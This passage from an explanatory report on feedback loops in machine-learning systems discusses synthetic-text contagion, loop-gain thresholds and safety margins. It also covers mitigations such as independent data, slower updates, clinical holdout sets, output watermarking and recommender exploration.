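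To show contagion, a study would have to change how much synthetic text a model trains on and measure the effect on later models. Wang did this on a small scale with GPT-2, fine-tuning a fresh copy for each generation on a mix of real text and the previous generation's output. The table gives the increase in perplexity on real text compared with models trained only on real text.

| Synthetic share | Increase after one generation | Increase after seven generations |
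|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 1.87 | 2.44 |
| 75% | 3.68 | 5.08 |
| 100% | 15.49 | 93.45 |

In the chains that included some real text in every generation, most of the damage came in the first round. If these chains were linear loops that had settled by the seventh generation, their gains would be about 0.14, 0.23 and 0.28. The fully synthetic chain deteriorated far more, which Wang considers consistent with an epidemic above its threshold. But its perplexity rose by 33 points between generations 1 and 3, 25 between 3 and 5, and 20 between 5 and 7. In a runaway loop with no limit, each rise would have been larger than the last, so either the gain was below 1 on this measure or the chain was already approaching a limit.

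### Warning signs and false alarms

As the gain g of a loop rises toward 1, disturbances take longer to fade. Half of a disturbance is gone after ln 0.5 / ln g rounds. If each round also brings an independent random shock, then as g rises, successive outputs become more alike and the outputs vary more widely over time.

| Gain | Rounds until a disturbance halves | Correlation between successive outputs | Variance, relative to no feedback |
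|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.99 | 50 |

Slow recovery is easiest to interpret after a brief, known disturbance, such as a promotion that ended on a known date. Even then, it can be a false alarm if people keep up a new habit regardless of what the model shows them, as may have happened after the bedtime videos.

Measuring a rise in autocorrelation, the correlation between outputs at different times, requires no intervention, but long news stories and seasonal trends can cause such a rise without feedback. Using autocorrelation to distinguish a gain of 0.9 from 1 at two standard errors also takes about 76 rounds, or more than six years for a model retrained monthly. Adding noise to thousands of separate predictions can give the same precision in a single round.

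A drop in diversity can reveal a loop that averages don't show. In Wang's fully synthetic chain, the share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.68 to 0.38. But diversity can also fall for other reasons, such as a major sporting event that narrows what people watch or a new spam filter that improves a dataset while making it less varied. A comparison group that the model doesn't influence would help rule out such causes.

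An improving number can be falsely reassuring. In some of the Baltimore simulations, the gap in patrols between Black and White neighbourhoods shrank because the trend favoured the group that had started with fewer patrols. Semsar and colleagues point out that the gap could pass through zero and widen in the other direction. A chart of the absolute gap would show steady improvement until the gap reached zero, so it is better to track the sign as well.

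All these signs work best when the gain rises gradually. If an update raises it from 0.5 to 1.2 overnight, there is no gradual rise to observe, and a disturbance grows tenfold in about 13 rounds. An agent can complete that many rounds within minutes, so for fast loops, testing the gain before release is more useful than watching for trends afterwards.

### How much margin to keep

A gain below 1 rules out runaway growth but not harm. At a gain of 0.9, a loop turns a constant bias of one percentage point into ten. Even at a gain of zero, the first effect, such as a wrongful arrest, may be unacceptable. Coupled loops can also amplify a disturbance before it fades. If two models each have a gain of 0.5, and the first also responds to the second with a cross gain of 5, the largest eigenvalue is 0.5. Yet a one-unit change in the second model puts the first 5 units above its baseline in each of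 the next two rounds. Operators should therefore choose a maximum gain based on how much amplification they can tolerate. If they can accept at most a fivefold increase, the gain of a single loop must not exceed 0.8.

It seems sensible to compare this maximum with the upper confidence limit of the measured gain instead of the estimate itself. If the estimate is 0.85 with a standard error of 0.1, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.85 + 1.645 × 0.1, or about 1.01. A gain of 0.85 would mean a stable loop with a total amplification of 6.7, but the data can't rule out runaway. With a standard error of 0.02, the limit would be 0.88 and the highest plausible amplification about 8.5. Underestimating a gain near 1 usually does much more harm than overestimating it by the same amount, because total amplification rises steeply there.

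This rule is an inference from the mathematics, not an established standard for AI systems, but nuclear safety has a close precedent. In a chain reaction, the ratio of neutrons produced to neutrons lost corresponds to the gain. The US regulation *Criticality accident requirements*, published in the eCFR, limits the estimated ratio to at most 0.95 for fresh fuel in storage racks flooded with water, at a 95% probability and 95% confidence level. It also requires the calculation to assume that the racks hold the most reactive fuel allowed.

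That last requirement matters because a confidence interval covers only the uncertainty the experiment measured, so it leaves out delayed effects, links to models nobody tested, and groups of users with unusually strong responses. An operator could follow the nuclear example by testing the loop under the conditions where its gain is likely to be highest. For coupled loops, the upper limit should apply to the largest eigenvalue magnitude. For a single loop with a negative gain, the lower limit must stay above −1.

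The rule's main drawback is that it can restrict a harmless system because someone measured it poorly. A more precise estimate requires more cases, which a small operator may not have. A large platform could usually collect them, so the rule would give it a reason to measure its loops before strengthening them.

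## Ways to weaken a loop while the system keeps running

Switching off a model whose gain is too high may disrupt the people and other software that depend on it. Because the gain is a product of links, an operator can instead lower it by weakening any one of them. Which link to weaken depends on which effects the operator wants to keep. Fybish and Susnjak use the example of a hospital model that warns of likely readmissions so that staff can prevent them. The hospital wants its warnings to change outcomes, so it should keep that link and stop the changed outcomes from misleading the next model. If a recommender pushes everyone towards the same few videos, its operator may instead need to change what it shows.

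### Mixing in independent data

Developers have the most control over the last link, from data to the next output. They can weaken it by training partly on data the model hasn't influenced. If such data make up a share s of the total, the loop acts only through the rest, and the gain falls from g to (1 − s)·g. A gain of 1.2 therefore falls below 1 when s exceeds about 17%, and reaches 0.8, for a total amplification of 5, when s is about 33%.

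Text from other models is a poor substitute for independent data. Wang tested this with GPT-2 by having one, three or five models supply the same total amount of synthetic text in each generation. Without any real text, perplexity after seven generations was 87.6 points above the control with one source and 85.6 points above it with three or five. When half the text was real, the increase was 2.20 points with one source and 2.18 with five. Real text therefore reduced the increase far more than extra models did. All the models were versions of GPT-2, so a more varied group might help more.

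The main difficulty is finding the data. Web archives from before 2022 contain little model-written text but nothing about recent events, so a model that relied heavily on them would be out of date. If a developer must train on model outputs, sampling them instead of always taking the most likely answer can lower g itself.

### Updating more slowly

A developer can also move only part of the way from the current model to the newly trained one. If a is the fraction moved, then

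x(t+1) = (1 − a)·x(t) + a·(g·x(t) + u)

and the gain becomes 1 − a + a·g.

| Original gain | With 20% independent data | Moving halfway (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −1.2 | −0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.9 |
| 1.2 | 0.96 | 1.1 |

Slower updating works well against overcorrection. At a gain of −1.5, each new model overshoots in the opposite direction, and updating only halfway (a = 0.5) removes most of the overshoot. Any a below 0.8 stabilises this loop, and a = 0.4 brings the gain to zero.

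Moving only part of the way to each new model can't stop runaway growth when g is above 1, because the new model is further from the resting point than the old one, so even a small step towards it makes the disturbance grow. It does slow the growth. Moving halfway reduces a gain of 1.2 to 1.1, so a disturbance takes about 7.3 rounds to double instead of 3.8.

Slower updating doesn't reduce the eventual effect of a constant push either. With g = 0.8, the output settles at 5u whatever the value of a. Moving halfway raises the gain per round to 0.9 but halves the push that enters each round, so these effects cancel. Slower updating also makes the model slower to follow real changes. Even without feedback, a model that moves halfway makes up only half of a sudden change in the first round.

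### Subtracting the estimated feedback

An operator who has measured the gain can subtract the feedback from each new prediction. If the true gain is g and the estimate is ĝ, the operator subtracts ĝ times the previously published prediction, which leaves a gain of g − ĝ. People still respond to the predictions as before, but most of their response no longer carries over to the next prediction.

Measuring the gain requires noise, and the noise makes predictions worse. In an appendix to their paper, Wager and colleagues compare the expected squared error from ignoring linear feedback with the error from estimating and subtracting it:

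ignoring: g²·M

subtracting: Var(ĝ)·M + σ²

Here M is the average square of the predictions, Var(ĝ) is the variance of the estimated gain, and σ is the standard deviation of the added noise.

Subtracting the estimated feedback can do more harm than ignoring it. Suppose that M is 1 and the true gain is 0.2, and take the other values from the simulations, which had 100,000 cases, a natural spread of 0.5 and noise of 0.25. Ignoring the feedback adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the mean squared error. The variance of the gain estimate is 0.5²/(0.25² × 100,000) = 0.00004, so subtraction adds 0.00004 + 0.25², or about 0.063. Nearly all of that comes from the noise needed to estimate the gain. At this noise level, subtraction helps only if the gain is larger than about 0.25.

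With noise of 0.1, the loss from subtraction falls to about 0.010, so subtraction becomes worthwhile. Wager and colleagues leave the best noise level open. Under this simple formula, the total loss is smallest when its two terms are equal, which here means noise of about 0.04 and a loss of 0.003. Subtraction is then worthwhile for any gain above about 0.06. An operator could also add noise in only one round out of ten and reuse the estimate in between.

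Reusing an old estimate is risky if the gain changes. If a redesign lowers the true gain from 0.6 to 0.1 and the operator keeps subtracting 0.6, the loop then has a gain of −0.5. Subtraction also leaves any constant feedback in place, because that feedback can't be measured from the noise. As an alternative, Wager and colleagues mention finding and removing the cause of the feedback. The policing correction, which discards more records from heavily patrolled areas, removes feedback without an estimate of the gain, but it requires knowing how the patrols affect the records.

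### Holding out people who get no predictions

In medicine, staff often don't record which treatments a risk score prompted, so the score's effect on outcomes is hard to subtract. Ignoring that effect can harm patients. Suppose a patient's risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment, and doctors give treatment in proportion to the predicted risk, reaching half the full amount at 30%. A prediction of 50% would lead to 83% of the full treatment and lower the risk to about 17%. A model repeatedly retrained on treated patients would instead settle on a prediction of 30%. Doctors would then give half the full treatment, and the prediction would look accurate because the patient's risk would be 30%, even though the higher prediction would have lowered it to about 17%.

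*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) uses an example adapted from the heart-disease score QRISK3. It proposes training each new model only on a holdout set of randomly chosen patients who get normal care without a score. The current model then doesn't affect its successor's training data, so the gain of the retraining loop is zero. This assumes that doctors treat holdout patients as they would if the score didn't exist, which may not be true if they have learned from other patients' scores. Patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace a holdout set, because doctors may have had reasons not to treat them.

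A larger holdout set makes the next model more accurate but leaves more patients without a score. If N is the total number of patients and n is the number held out, the expected number of bad outcomes is

k₁·n + k₂(n)·(N − n)

where k₁ is the average risk without a score and k₂(n) is the average risk with a score trained on n patients. If the excess risk from an imperfect score shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the best n grows with the square root of N. A population 100 times larger then needs a holdout set only 10 times larger.

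Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied this to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They assumed 400,000 pregnancies over five years. One algorithm gave a best size of 10,271 (90% interval 8,103 to 12,438) and another gave 13,313, both about 3% of the pregnancies. The expected numbers of cases were 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size hardly matters in this range. The researchers advise erring toward a larger size, because expected harm can rise much faster below the best size than above it. They lacked the original patient records and used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with n, so the numbers are only illustrative.

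They also prove that, if risks drift over time and accurate scores help patients, the total cost of using holdout sets grows more slowly than the population. The cost of any method with a lasting bias grows in proportion to the population. In their simulation, the cost of keeping an old model rose steadily, and retraining on treated patients did even worse. With holdout sets, the cost stayed low except for brief rises while patients went without scores.

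Withholding a score from a particular patient may still be unfair, even if the population benefits. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, compare three ways to choose which patients go without a score.

| Method | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Random patients | Represents the population | Patients lose a useful score without having agreed to it |
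| Random hospitals or regions | Everyone in one place gets the same care | Care differs between places, and the places may be unrepresentative |
| Volunteers | Patients agree and can withdraw | Volunteers differ from other patients, so the next model may be biased |

Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout set defensible for SPARRA, a Scottish score that predicts emergency hospital admission within a year. Family doctors use it alongside much other information, and any harm from withholding the score is likely to be small and slow. They reject a holdout set for the Epic Sepsis Model, which updates its predictions every 15 minutes for patients already in hospital. A missed warning could be fatal, and very ill patients can't freely consent. The harm from an inaccurate model is also greatest in such cases, so doctors often can't withhold scores from the patients who most need uncontaminated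 ones.

A holdout group is easier to set up before launch than afterwards. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Scottish doctors could already see the third version of SPARRA when researchers were building its successor. The patients' observed risk may therefore have been lower than without the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend planning how to update a model before deploying it.

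### Marking and filtering a model's outputs

Developers can't choose who sees model-written text on the open web, but they can try to recognise that text and leave it out of training. Researchers at Google worked on this more than a decade before ChatGPT. Their translation system learned from pairs of web pages in two languages, some of which contained machine translations. Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011), in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, searched the pages' source code for translation plug-ins. Pages with plug-ins accounted for 50.6% of the Tagalog-English text they had collected, 44.5% of the Hindi-English text and 41.9% of the Galician-English text.

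Their watermark works as follows:

1. The system generates 100 possible translations of a sentence.
2. A secret function turns each translation into a string of 1s and 0s that looks random.
3. The system publishes a translation with many 1s, unless it is much worse than the best one.
4. To test a document later, the developer applies the same function and counts the 1s. Ordinary text should have about half, so a significantly higher share indicates a watermark.

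Short texts are hard to classify. If 55% of 1,000 digits are 1s, that share is about 3.2 standard deviations above half, which is strong evidence. With only 100 digits, the same share is one standard deviation above half.

In a test on French, the method detected 85% of watermarked text by word count. Translation quality fell by 0.2 points from 26.45 on the BLEU scale, a 0-to-100 measure of similarity to human translations. A version based on sequences of three to five words is more robust because changing one word leaves most sequences intact. It detected 77% of watermarked text and wrongly flagged 4.7% of unmarked text.

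A watermark identifies only text from systems that use the same secret function, so another company's output looks unmarked. In the earlier example, the developer's own models wrote 6% of its training data and other companies' models wrote 18%. If a watermark on the developer's models had the error rates of the more robust version, filtering out text detected as marked would reduce the developer's share to about 1.5%. The share from other companies' models would rise to 19%, because most of their text would remain in a smaller dataset. The filter would also delete almost as much unmarked text as marked text.

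If developers remove only their own models' output, a strong loop between companies can remain. In the earlier example of ten models, each with a gain of 0.2 and cross gains of 0.1, the largest eigenvalue was 1.1. If every developer perfectly removed its own model's text, the eigenvalue would fall to 0.9. The loop would be stable, but it would still amplify a push shared by all ten models by a factor of ten. Developers could remove more by sharing access to their detectors, though this would also make the watermarks easier to evade.

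Newer watermarks face similar trade-offs. *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (2026) describes a method for models that reason before answering, which leaves the reasoning unmarked and favours words in the answer that fit the intended meaning. On German-to-English translation, its detection score (AUC) was about 87 out of 100 for both models tested. This means the detector ranks a random marked text above a random unmarked one about 87% of the time. It doesn't mean the detector catches 87% of marked text, so the score can't be compared directly with the French result.

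Provenance records, which identify who or what made a file, avoid these statistical errors. But when someone copies text into a web page, the record usually isn't copied with it. A general detector of AI writing needs neither a watermark nor a record, so it can also weaken loops between companies, but it makes the errors described in the section on web text.

In Wang's epidemic model of synthetic text, the rate at which people detect and clean contaminated datasets affects the reproduction number more than any other parameter, though this ranking depends on the ranges assumed for the parameters. With the other parameters at their baseline values, the cleaning rate would have to rise about eightfold, from 0.099 to about 0.80 a month, to bring the reproduction number down to 1.

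*Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a filter that selects synthetic examples by their effect on the next model. People or a machine first label some early data as good or bad. The researchers then train the filter to recognise good examples and to choose a set that brings the model's parameters closer to those estimated from the good data alone. If the filter reduces the squared error by 19% in each round, the error itself falls to 90% of its previous value, so the gain is 0.9.

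According to their abstract, the model converges even when each generation has the same amount of data. However, the proof assumes that random error shrinks towards zero over the generations, which normally requires growing datasets. With a constant amount of data and a gain of 0.9, the variance would level off at about 5.3 times the amount added in each round. The loop still wouldn't run away, but the model wouldn't converge to the truth. The filter also depends on trusted labels. If the labels favour fluent but false text, the filter will pull the model towards the wrong target.

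### Showing people what the model is unsure about

A recommender can weaken the link from its scores to people's behaviour by exploring, or showing items it has little data on. If it fills a fraction e of its slots regardless of its scores, the gain falls to (1 − e)·g, as with independent training data. Most platforms explore less randomly than this, so the reduction is usually smaller.

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* reports three kinds of experiment on a Google short-video platform with billions of users. In the first, Google reserved some slots for new and rarely watched videos, and gave the treatment and control groups separate sets of videos. The researchers counted how many videos reached a given number of positive interactions once they had left the reserved slots and had to compete normally.

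| Positive interactions after exploration | Period | Increase in videos reaching this number |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | 119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | 58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | 48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | 51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | 53.8% |

Many videos apparently lacked an audience only because the recommender had never shown them to enough viewers. Breaking that loop explains only part of the increase, because creators in the treatment group also began to make more videos that succeeded. This widened the gap between the groups over time.

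The second experiment tested whether a larger supply of successful videos benefits users. For four weeks, Google hid a random part of the catalogue from some users. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. This is only indirect evidence for exploration, because hiding random videos also removes some that were already popular.

The third tested a method that explores most where the model is least certain. For each video, the method draws a random score from a range around the prediction, and the range is wider when the model has less relevant data. Over six weeks, positive interactions with new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age. Users responded positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users increased gradually. The benefit to users was visible in an ordinary A/B test, which often misses it.

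Newer field evidence supports this. Pinterest ran a long-term test that removed fresh content from one group's feeds and the same amount of randomly chosen content from another's, which is a fairer comparison than removing content from only one group. *PinEqualizer* (2026) reports that fresh content improved long-term retention enough to outweigh the short-term losses from exploration. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) reports that the video platform Kwai finds an initial 200 viewers for each new video. Kwai then checks whether more videos reach a much larger audience, which happens only if the ordinary recommender also shows them.

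Tests that divide the catalogue may understate the value of exploration. In *The Price of Isolation* (2026), one group of viewers saw content from 10% of creators and a comparison group from 70%. With the smaller catalogue, views of new and little-known stories fell by only 1.2%, but the number watched to the end fell by 19.0%. Viewers turned slightly more to established content. A small catalogue probably contains fewer new stories that suit each viewer, so exploration benefits them less.

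Exploration makes users spend some time on things they don't like. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) argues that each person has a limit beyond which more novelty doesn't help and may reduce engagement. A platform that explores equally with everyone could therefore bore some users and drive others away.

None of these experiments reports the gain before and after exploration. More successful new videos are a good sign that a loop has weakened, but they don't show by how much.

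### Measuring the gain before and after

Other parts of a system can undo a change meant to weaken a loop. *Breaking the Loop* (2026), which compares six ways to promote new music on YouTube Music's homepage, warns that filters and other ranking models adapt when users start to see different songs. These adaptations can amplify the intended effect or cancel it. An operator should therefore measure the gain before the change, soon after it, and again when the other models have retrained.

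Comparing two measurements takes more data than comparing one with a fixed limit, because the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 times that of each estimate. With a natural spread of 0.5 and noise of 0.1, detecting a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 at two standard errors takes 20,000 cases for each estimate. Detecting a gap of the same size between one estimate and a fixed limit takes 10,000.

The gain could also change between the two measurements for unrelated reasons, such as an election that alters what people read. To rule this out, the operator can run the old and new versions at the same time on randomly chosen groups, with separate training data for each.

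For a retraining loop, the developer can repeat the test with two slightly different models. In the Gaussian example, models 0.2 apart had successors 0.1 apart. If the developer takes 40% of the training data from an independent source, the successors should be 0.06 apart, so the gain would be 0.3. If they are still 0.1 apart, the deployed model probably influences the supposedly independent data too.

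After a switch to slower updating, the gain per round can be misleading, so the operator should instead compare the final effects of a small constant push. The operator should also track the outcome the measure was meant to improve. The bedtime messages Luo and colleagues studied, for example, had the opposite of their intended effect.

Platforms that explore by adding random amounts to their scores already have most of what they need for such checks. If they record each random amount along with the item's next score, they can estimate the gain continuously without adding more noise to their predictions.
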